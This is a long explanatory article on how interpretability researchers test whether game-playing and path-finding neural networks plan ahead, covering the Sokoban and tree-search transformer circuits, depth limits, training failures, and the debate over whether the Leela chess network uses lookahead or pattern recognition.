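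The account of the Sokoban network also let researchers repair some of its failures. On grids much larger than those used in training, planned routes faded before they connected. The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before. A list of patterns that merely matched the network's behaviour would probably not have suggested this repair.

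The explanation is still incomplete. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels and do not know what determines when the network switches between boxes. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts, but all of them had the same architecture and played the same game.

Even with the trained network available, working out how it plans is harder than finding the moves it represents. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI agents the Sokoban network and withheld the 11 findings of Bush and colleagues. The agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They did best at showing that the network represents future moves. They did less well at interventions and at explaining how plans form, and they did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

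### Extra time before the first move

A network that improves its plan step by step should play better with more steps. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 2024 by showing the Sokoban network the same level several times before letting it move. Six of these thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%. When the network failed a level that it could solve with the extra time, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time also made the plan that their probe read from the activations longer and more accurate.

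The network sometimes gains time on its own by walking in a circle before it touches a box, even though each step carries a small penalty. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the circles it would have made in the first five steps.

On their own, these results support planning but don't establish it. Most information moves one square per update, so a static rule that compares distant parts of the grid might also need several steps to give the right answer. The benefit of extra time is convincing evidence here because the researchers saw the plan improve during that time and had separate evidence that the plan controlled the moves.

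An ordinary transformer that chooses a move in one forward pass can't be tested this way, because it repeats the same computation and gives the same probabilities each time it receives the same board. Any lookahead has to happen within its layers during that pass.

### Working backward through the layers

Path-finding tasks show how a transformer can look ahead. In the graph below, the network starts at S and has to reach the goal, G.

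```
        A --> B --> G
       /
  S --
       \
        C --> D --> E
```

The correct first step is A, but nothing next to S distinguishes A from C. To work forward, the network would have to follow both branches. Working backward is easier, because only B leads to G and only A leads to B.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found a circuit that works backward in this way. They trained a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The input listed the tree's connections as pairs of nodes, followed by the goal and the starting node. The network found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 trees not seen in training.

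In the graph above, the circuit's first layer would join the two ends of each connection, so that the position for B also stores A and the position for G also stores B. It would also copy the goal to the last position in the input, where the network produces its answer. In layer 2, an attention head would find the connection that ends in G and copy B to the last position. In layer 3, another head would find the connection that ends in B and copy A, which gives the network the node that follows S.

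To test this account, the researchers swapped a head's output between two different trees that had the same node at the height where the head was expected to work. If the head carries only that node's identity, the swap should make no difference. The network kept nearly all of its performance for paths of up to five steps.

This test is more specific than ordinary patching, which may show only that a component matters. The researchers predicted exactly what information each head carried, replaced everything else, and found that the network still worked.

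The network has six layers, one of which prepares the input, so the circuit can climb at most five steps. For longer paths, the network also works backward from other nodes in the tree, stores these partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as those for commas, and then joins them. When the researchers replaced the stored paths with ones from another tree, the network's choices changed little for paths of up to five steps but substantially for longer ones.

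The researchers analysed only inputs that listed the connections from the leaves to the root, so the model may use somewhat different circuits for other orders. Planning is also easier in a tree than in most games, because each node has a single parent. In a board game, many earlier positions can lead to the same win, and the opponent chooses every other move.

### A shortcut that disfavours dead ends

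The same transformer has a second mechanism for paths too long for the backward circuit. It identifies the possible next nodes and favours those that lead to other nodes. In the trees used for training, this is a good guess when the goal is far away, because a node with no further connections can only be the end of a path.

Brinkmann and colleagues traced this to attention heads in the last two layers. These heads read most of the connections in the list but skip those that leave the current node. Each connection they read lowers the logit of the node it points to and raises the logit of the node it comes from. As a result, the logit falls for a dead end elsewhere in the tree and rises for a possible next node that has outgoing connections. For most other nodes, the two effects roughly cancel.

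The component that suppresses dead ends checks which nodes have further connections and does not follow any path to the goal. The researchers call this "one-step lookahead", but it works like a static rule. The network also has a working lookahead circuit, but this component does not use it.

This shortcut could even disfavour a winning move. The goal in these trees is always a dead end. Suppose the current node leads to the goal and to another node that has connections of its own. The shortcut would raise the other node's logit and leave the goal's unchanged. Since only differences between logits matter, the shortcut alone would favour the other node over the goal.

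This is an inference from how the heads affect the logits, and the heads may behave differently so close to the goal. The network's accuracy shows that the backward circuit or some other component normally corrects any such penalty. But if a researcher removed only the shortcut in these positions, the winning move's relative score could rise, and the researcher might wrongly attribute the penalty to the network's lookahead. A researcher could make the same mistake with Leela's final MLP block.

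### How layers limit the number of steps

In the simplest backward circuit, each extra step on the path requires another layer. The graph above needs three layers: one to prepare the connections and two to climb from G to A. If each branch had one more node, a three-layer network using this circuit would stop one step short and have to guess.

A network can reach further back by working in parallel. Suppose the first layer stores each node's parent at that node's position. In the second layer, each position can read what is stored at its parent's position and so find the node two steps back. The third layer can reach four steps back, and the fourth can reach eight. The distance doubles with each layer because every position extends its own partial path at the same time.

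Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, used this kind of doubling to prove that a transformer with $k$ layers, where $k$ is at least 3, can look ahead

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps in a graph. The table compares this with a circuit that uses one layer to prepare the input and then climbs one step per layer.

| Layers | One step per layer | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
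| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 8 | 7 | 33 |
| 15 | 14 | 4,097 |

The number of layers alone therefore gives a weak upper limit on lookahead. Leela has 15 layers, but the clearest evidence that it represents future moves fades around ply 7.

Ma and Sojoudi constructed the weights for the doubling network. They also proved that training can produce a search procedure, but only for two-layer networks that write out each step of the search. Their results don't show that training would produce the doubling method.

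Doubling also suits paths better than games. A path from S to B can be joined to a path from B to G to give a path from S to G. A forced win has to work against every reply by the opponent, so it branches at every second ply, and its two halves are harder to join. The figures in the right-hand column are therefore not estimates of how many plies a game-playing transformer could search.

Ma and Sojoudi proved a limit on one-layer transformers for a much simpler task, in which the input lists a graph's connections and the network must say where a given node leads. To answer correctly for every graph with many connections, a one-layer transformer needs an attention block whose capacity grows with the square of the number of nodes. A two-layer transformer can do even a full search, writing out its steps, with much less capacity.

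This proof does not rule out good play by a one-layer tic-tac-toe network. The board has only nine squares, so the required capacity is small. Because the rules never change, the network can store the winning lines in its weights, as the hand-built fork neuron does, and may then need no step-by-step calculation. The path-finding networks receive a new graph each time, so they can't store the connections this way.

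### When training misses the solution

A network may have enough layers to plan and still not learn to. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained eight-layer transformers with 1.6 million parameters on graphs like the one above. They trained each network on branches of a single length and asked it only for the first node on the correct branch.

The network learned to plan when each branch had three nodes after the start, but failed with four or more. Adding layers, attention heads or width did not help. In the failed runs with few branches, it learned to output one of the nodes next to the start, scoring the same as a random guess, and then memorised the training graphs.

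Eight layers are more than enough to trace a path back through four nodes, so the failure came from training. A partly built backward circuit does no better than guessing, so training does little to improve it until the whole circuit works. According to earlier research that Xu and colleagues cite, small transformers can plan at least 15 steps in one forward pass if their training includes easy problems as well as hard ones. The network can then learn a short version of the procedure and extend it.

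Large language models had a similar problem when they were not allowed to write out their reasoning. After training on a single branch length, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, learned to plan with at most five nodes per branch. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached seven using examples in the prompt. Some of the models trained on five-node branches could then solve problems with branches of up to eight nodes, although training directly on six, seven or eight had failed.

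When the researchers trained language models to write out the path backward, the models solved branches of 20 nodes after only 20 training updates. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) examines the same trade-off between written steps and layers in one-layer transformers, which write the path from the goal back to the root and then write it forward.

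The training objective can also make planning harder to learn. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers to write the whole path on graphs with two branches. With ordinary next-token training, the network chose the correct branch only 50% of the time, however much data it received. A network also trained to predict the token after the next one reached 100% with 500,000 examples. Both networks produced one token at a time when tested, so the difference came from training.

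In next-token training, the network predicts each node from the correct path so far. In the graph above, only the first choice requires planning. Given A, the network can find B by following the only connection that leaves A, and it can then find G in the same way. With this shortcut, the network can predict most of the path correctly without learning to choose between A and C.

The shortcut is only part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every step, where following a single connection does not work. On these trees, next-token training began to succeed as data and network size increased, but predicting two or more tokens still worked better in most settings.

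To find out why, they analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a graph with two branches, S to A to G and S to C to E. The network can solve this task if its first layer fetches the goal and its second layer finds the node that leads to it. The goal always appears just before S at the end of the input, so the first layer only has to look back one position.

At the start of training, however, the second layer spreads its attention evenly over the input, and the first layer's training signal passes through the second. The position just before S always holds the goal, G, and never the correct next node, A. Next-token training therefore pushes the first layer away from the position it needs. Predicting two tokens adds a second output, which is computed directly from the first layer and must produce G. This trains the first layer to retrieve the goal, and the second layer can then learn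 to find A.

The proof shows that training can lead a network away from a solution it has the capacity for. But the proof covers a very short path, where the answer is the node next to the goal. Xu and colleagues excluded such graphs from their tests because a network can solve them by matching a simple pattern. The attention of a larger, eight-layer transformer followed the same backward order on longer branches, which suggests that the explanation extends beyond the simplified case.

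The two studies also agree more closely than their main results suggest. Next-token training failed on five-node paths. These have four nodes after the start, which is also the length at which Xu and colleagues' small transformer stopped learning.

A board-game transformer trained only to predict the next move may face the same obstacles, even if it has enough layers to look several plies ahead. But games provide the mixture of easy and hard problems that helped path-finding networks. A typical training set contains wins at ply 1, forks that win at ply 3 and longer combinations, so a network rewarded for good moves could learn to recognise short wins and build on them.

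## Deciding between lookahead and pattern recognition

In the Sokoban and path-finding networks, researchers could follow a plan through the weights. They have not done this for Leela, and people who accept the Leela experiments still disagree about whether the results show lookahead. The most detailed objection is in p.b.'s forum post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) and in p.b.'s earlier comments on Jenner's announcement of the chess results.

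### Patterns that span several moves

The critic accepts that Leela's activations carry information about the square where a later move will land, and that damaging this information changes the current move. But the critic argues that a network that has only learned a multi-move pattern would give the same results, because it too has to check that a rook can reach h4 before it plays the knight sacrifice on g6. The disagreement is about how the network obtained that information.

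Suppose a black bishop stands on d2 in that puzzle. After the sacrifice and the rook's move to h4, the bishop can block the check by moving to h6, so the sacrifice fails. A pattern-matching network has to learn this exception from examples. It may have a general circuit for working out where bishops can go, but without such examples it won't learn to apply that circuit to this sacrifice. A network with lookahead would work through the moves to the position with the rook on h4 and find the block there, even if no training game had contained it.

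The difference should grow with the length of the combination. There are so many possible long combinations that nearly every one is new, so stored patterns can't cover them. The critic also says that an experienced human would play the g6 sacrifice instantly in a fast game, which makes it a poor example of a move that requires calculation.

Jenner replied that the two explanations lie on a continuum. If the training games included a single case of a bishop on h6 blocking a rook's checkmate from h4, the network might learn the block for only those squares. Or it might learn it for rook checkmates anywhere on that file, for all rook checkmates, or for bishop checkmates as well. It might even apply the idea when the rook is trapping a queen. The far end of the continuum is a tree search with no chess-specific knowledge, whose success depends only on how deep and how wide the problem is. Jenner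 placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing the attention heads that do the same job across a broad range of positions.

The critic replied that the objection doesn't require a sharp boundary between lookahead and pattern recognition, only that something clearly on the pattern-recognition side could produce the published results. This reply accounts well for the patching results. It accounts less convincingly for the heads that treat ply 3 and ply 5 alike, although Cruz, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, describes what they do as general pattern matching.

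### Erasing a pattern from half of the training data

The critic proposed a thought experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher would train one network to output both the best move in each chess position and whether the player can force checkmate. The researcher would choose a tactical pattern and remove every example of it from the checkmate data, but leave it in the move data. The trained network would still play the combination, and the experiment would test whether it also predicts the checkmate.

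A network that relies on patterns should fail, because this pattern was never labelled as a forced mate in its training. But a network with lookahead has already learned the moves, so it can follow them to the final position and identify it as checkmate. The critic expected a score at or near zero, and would take that as evidence that the network had not learned lookahead.

Jenner expected the network to predict the checkmate correctly if the erased pattern was very narrow, but was much less sure about a broad pattern, such as all back-rank mates (in which a rook or queen attacks a king trapped on its home row). The network's design would also matter, because if both outputs are simple readouts from the same layers, what the network learns for one can carry over to the other.

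That last point means a success would not prove lookahead. The shared layers might mark the sacrifice on g6 as a strong forcing move. If strong forcing moves near the king usually lead to checkmate in the remaining data, the checkmate output could get the erased pattern right from this mark alone, without any representation of the final position.

A stricter version would also remove a defence, such as the bishop's return to h6, from both sets of data, then compare positions with and without the bishop on d2. A network that follows the line should predict checkmate only when the bishop is absent, while one that relies only on the mark should predict it in both cases. A failure would also be ambiguous, because the network might use lookahead to choose moves but not to predict checkmate.

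### Leela's confidence in composed problems

A related test in the post required no retraining. Besides move probabilities, Leela outputs the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. If it picks the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, it should also give a high chance of winning, but that chance may be low if it picks the move because it looks natural.

The test started with 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers try to make the first move hard to guess, and their positions look unlike those from ordinary games, so a network that relies on familiar patterns should struggle with them. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 left. In many of these, White wins easily and the hard part is winning as fast as possible, which Leela was not trained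 to do. The final set therefore contained only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half the problems, although a chess position typically has about 30 legal moves. The table compares Leela's outputs with what the critic expected from a player who calculates.

| Comparison | Expected from calculation | Result |
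|---|---|---|
| Short and long mates | Long mates are harder | Leela solved long mates more often |
| Predicted chance of winning in solved mates | Lower for longer mates | About 40% at every length |
| Solved and unsolved mates | Much higher chance when solved | About 40% and 30% |
| Solved problems in which White has far fewer pieces | High chance of winning despite the deficit | Close to zero |

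The critic accepted that Leela might combine pattern recognition with some lookahead, but thought deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of its strength.

Jenner thought the problems were too hard for the test to work. Leela might often get the first move right by luck, because the move is a natural one, without seeing why it wins. Its low predicted chance of winning would then accurately reflect what it had understood, but would be little evidence about positions where it does find the combination. To avoid this, Jenner and colleagues had discarded puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. The critic had considered the same filter but rejected it, expecting people to object that the problems had been chosen because transformers are bad at them.

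Anyone with the problem set could test Jenner's explanation. If it is right, the weaker network should give a fair amount of probability to many of the correct first moves. Leela should be less confident than in the filtered puzzles, and should often go wrong later in the line even after starting correctly. The patching effects should also be smaller.

The four comparisons differ in strength as evidence. The result for length is weak because the composer of a short problem has few later moves in which to put a surprise, and so tends to put it in the first. Length is therefore confounded with difficulty, as acknowledged in the post. The small gap between solved and unsolved problems could also come from differences between the positions. The result for material is stronger, since a player who has found a forced mate has no reason to worry about missing pieces.

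Even so, it shows only that Leela's estimate of the result does not reflect the mate. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found that lookahead operates normally in forgotten puzzles, so Leela can represent the later moves of a line and still output the wrong move. In 97.0% of those puzzles, Leela rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it preferred. Its estimates can therefore favor a better move than the one it chose, once the first move of each line has been played. A low estimate before that move is weak evidence that Leela represents no later moves, and better evidence that it does not reliably judge where a line ends. The critic regards that judgment as an essential part of lookahead.

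### When an algorithm looks like a list of checks

A commenter on the study that described OthelloGPT as a bag of heuristics raised the opposite worry, that researchers might find a list of simple neurons and wrongly conclude that the network has no algorithm. The commenter gave the example of an ordinary program that finds legal moves using a few nested loops over squares and directions. A processor running this program performs a long series of small local checks, and without the source code, the only sign of a procedure is the order of the checks. A transformer can make all the checks at once, in which case there is no order to observe.

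So a network with many single-purpose neurons, like the ones Singh and colleagues described in OthelloGPT, could still be running an algorithm. Another commenter explained why few alternatives may have been available. Working out which pieces a move flips requires knowing who owned them after the previous move, and so on back to the start of the game. That can take up to 60 sequential steps, but OthelloGPT has only eight layers. Applying one general rule at every location may also require no fewer resources than giving each location its own neurons.

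If every list of checks could count as an algorithm, the claim would be empty. The first commenter borrowed a criterion from circuit complexity, the study of how many simple operations a fixed circuit needs to solve a problem. A fixed circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so a task such as addition requires a family of circuits, one for each size. If the circuits could differ in any way, they could store the answers, even to problems that no computer program can solve. Theorists therefore often require that a single program can generate the whole family. By analogy, the commenter proposed that a list of neurons represents an algorithm if a short rule can generate the list.

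The hand-built threat neurons for tic-tac-toe meet this criterion because one rule generates all 24 of them: for each line and each square in it, one neuron fires if that square is empty and the player holds the other two. A network with such a set, equally strong for every line, has learned a small algorithm. But the algorithm only finds threats on the current board and does not compute replies. A short generating rule therefore distinguishes an algorithm from a loose collection of habits, but not lookahead from a static rule.

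When detecting forks, part of a lookahead search can be the same computation as pattern recognition. A move creates a fork if two lines through the square it fills each contain one of the player's marks and one other empty square. Tic-tac-toe has 22 pairs of lines that share a square, and each pair allows four such arrangements, so 88 neurons can detect every fork. A lookahead search would try each first move and check whether it leaves two winning squares. If this part of the search is written as a single layer of checks on the current board, it becomes the same 88 neurons.

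A researcher who found those neurons could not say whether the network had learned fork patterns or a compressed search. In a single layer, there would be no difference between the two. They differ only if the network computes the result of a possible move at one stage and uses it at a later one. The researcher can then change that intermediate result and see whether the network's choice of move changes.

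### Three programs that make the same moves

Tic-tac-toe is so small that very different programs can play it identically. One program could look up the best move in a table of all 4,520 unfinished positions. Another could apply ranked rules with stored exceptions, as Garrido Merchán's network does. A third could run minimax. If all three break ties the same way, they make the same move in every legal position, so no test on those positions can tell them apart.

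The distinction is still meaningful because the programs work differently internally. Minimax computes a value for the position after each candidate move, and changing that value changes its choice. The table has no such value, and the rules compute facts about the current lines, such as whether the opponent has a threat.

The programs also differ on boards that never occur in a game. There are $3^9 = 19{,}683$ ways to fill nine squares with X, O or nothing, and 14,205 of them can't arise in legal play. Many of these have empty squares and no completed line, so a researcher can still ask for the best move after specifying whose turn it is. Minimax solves them unchanged. The table has no entry for them, and the rules fail on any that would need another stored exception. Nagar and Tan's model in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* kept playing ordinary legal moves on impossible boards, so a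 researcher could score such moves against minimax.

The erased-pattern experiment provides much weaker evidence in tic-tac-toe, because a fork has no equivalent of the bishop on d2. If X makes two threats and O can't win immediately, X always wins at ply 3. A network that has learned "a fork wins" from some forks can apply the rule to an erased one and be right every time, as a search would be.

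Fork avoidance is a more useful test, because when X holds two opposite corners and O holds the centre, O can lose by making a threat. But only two boards fit that description, and they are rotations of each other, so a test that held them out would effectively have a single example.

### Larger boards and withheld positions

Larger boards rule out one of the three explanations. The table below extends tic-tac-toe to larger boards, where a player needs a full row, column or diagonal to win. The table's last column counts every way to fill the board, including those that no legal game can reach.

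| Board | Neurons to detect every win | Neurons to detect every fork | Ways to fill the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 24 | 88 | 19,683 |
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 288 | about 43 million |
| 5 × 5 | 60 | 736 | about 847 billion |

Good play on the largest board would be strong evidence that a small network isn't relying on memorised answers, because it can't store one for each of billions of positions. The network could still be using static rules, since detectors for every win and fork would fit easily into one of OthelloGPT's layers of 2,048 neurons. Longer combinations are harder to handle with static rules, because each additional pair of plies multiplies the number of patterns. The most informative test would train a network on every short combination and some long ones, then present long combinations that arrange familiar parts in new ways.

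In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's choice of move. They withheld whole classes of position rather than a tactic, removing about 2.5 million positions that can arise only through pawn promotion from a set of about 528 million. In some of these, for example, White has three queens, or one side has two bishops on squares of the same colour.

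The model found the complete solution to 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles from the withheld classes. Its success on the withheld classes rules out a table of known positions as the explanation. But a third queen moves like the other two, and most mating patterns look the same with or without it. A network with good static rules should therefore do nearly as well on the withheld positions, so the result does not answer the critic's objection.

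The model had more difficulty with unfamiliar starting positions. In a tournament of Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, it ranked between the two weakest of five Stockfish settings, whereas in standard chess it had ranked between the third and fourth weakest. Against opponents on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1571 and 1550. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position, while people also depend on remembered openings and so play worse in Chess960, as the model does.

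The drop against Stockfish suggests that the model relies on familiar positions, but it does not rule out lookahead. By the critic's own definition, lookahead builds on learned move prediction and position evaluation. Both can get worse in unfamiliar positions even if the procedure that combines them still works.

A network can also fail on unfamiliar boards when the task requires no lookahead. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) tested whether a transformer could tell from a finished tic-tac-toe board if X had won. Its accuracy was 80.91% on ordinary test boards and 60.49% on boards whose spatial statistics were contrary to those in the training data. The paper's own method fell only from 98.19% to 94.64%, so the second set was not simply much harder. The task only requires finding a completed line on the board, but the transformer had learned something less reliable than the rule for doing so.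 A researcher should therefore check that a network can still recognise a finished game on new boards before treating its failure on them as evidence against lookahead.

### Changing the rules

Cruz suggested testing Leela's mechanisms on chess with slightly different rules, but a change of rules can make a search program fail too. Mészáros and colleagues had their model play Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The model came last in the tournament, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. But standard Stockfish can't play Horde either, because Black's goal is no longer checkmate, so the researchers had to use a version that supports the variant. A network could look several plies ahead in Horde and still play badly because it was looking for the wrong ending.

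The critic proposed briefly retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A general lookahead procedure should adapt quickly, while stored patterns of attack and defence should be of little use. Jenner also expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mainly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition. Since both explanations predict faster learning, the experiment could distinguish them only if someone first worked out how much faster Leela should learn under each. The critic also expected the result to be hard to interpret.

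Tic-tac-toe allows a more controlled test. Suppose a network predicts both the best move and the result of the game. A researcher then reverses the rules, so that completing a line loses, and continues training the network only on finished boards with the new results. If the network chooses moves by predicting later positions and their values, its choices could change at plies that the new training never covered. If it uses static rules to choose moves, there is no reason to expect its choices to follow the new results.

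A change at ply 1 alone would not be enough to show lookahead, because both outputs might share a neuron that detects lines. The researcher should look at positions where the reversed result comes at ply 2 or 3. If nothing changes, the extra training may have altered only the output that predicts results, so in this test too, a change is more informative than no change.

### Disagreements about words and about predictions

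Much of the dispute is about what "lookahead" means. The critic uses the word for a general procedure that evaluates the positions a line would produce, and so works even on combinations that are new to the network. Jenner and colleagues require only that the network represent specific later moves and use them to choose the current one. Leela could meet their definition in the filtered puzzles but not the critic's, and no experiment can show which definition is correct.

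People also disagree about what counts as "search". A commenter on the chess results saw no principled difference between search and lookahead, since a network would have no reason to examine a line except to compare it with others. Jenner thinks a network could examine one promising line and fall back on a safe move if the line fails. This part of the disagreement can be tested. Cruz found that in positions with two good lines, L12H12, the head that carries information from the ply-3 square to the ply-1 square, handled each line separately. This is consistent with the network evaluating the two lines independently, though it could compare them elsewhere.

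The two sides agree on several factual points. Jenner found it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from lookahead. The critic argued that a network moving from patterns to search should reach a turning point, after which it can discard much of its stored knowledge, and that Leela has not reached it. Jenner doubted that this idea was clear, but also expected most of Leela's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. By the end of the exchange, Jenner could not name an experiment whose result they would clearly predict differently.

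In their earlier comments, they expected different results when a narrow pattern is missing from the checkmate data. They also disagreed about whether Leela's low confidence in composed problems reflects how it normally chooses moves or only the difficulty of the problems. Testing Jenner's predictions about the weaker network and the later moves would help settle that.

In the interview with Filan, Jenner also guessed that some lookahead is always running, because a circuit is probably hard to switch off completely, but that it has little influence when heuristics already give the answer. If so, probes should detect later moves in easy positions too, but patching the same squares should have little effect there.

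The choice of definition often makes no difference for a neuron that penalises winning moves. If the neuron responds only to the marks on the current board, it is not performing lookahead under either definition. The choice matters when the neuron receives information about a move that the network has represented but not yet played. Under Jenner's definition, it is enough to show that changing the represented move changes the penalty and, through it, the network's choice. The critic's definition also requires evidence that the mechanism correctly assesses the resulting position in combinations that were missing from training.
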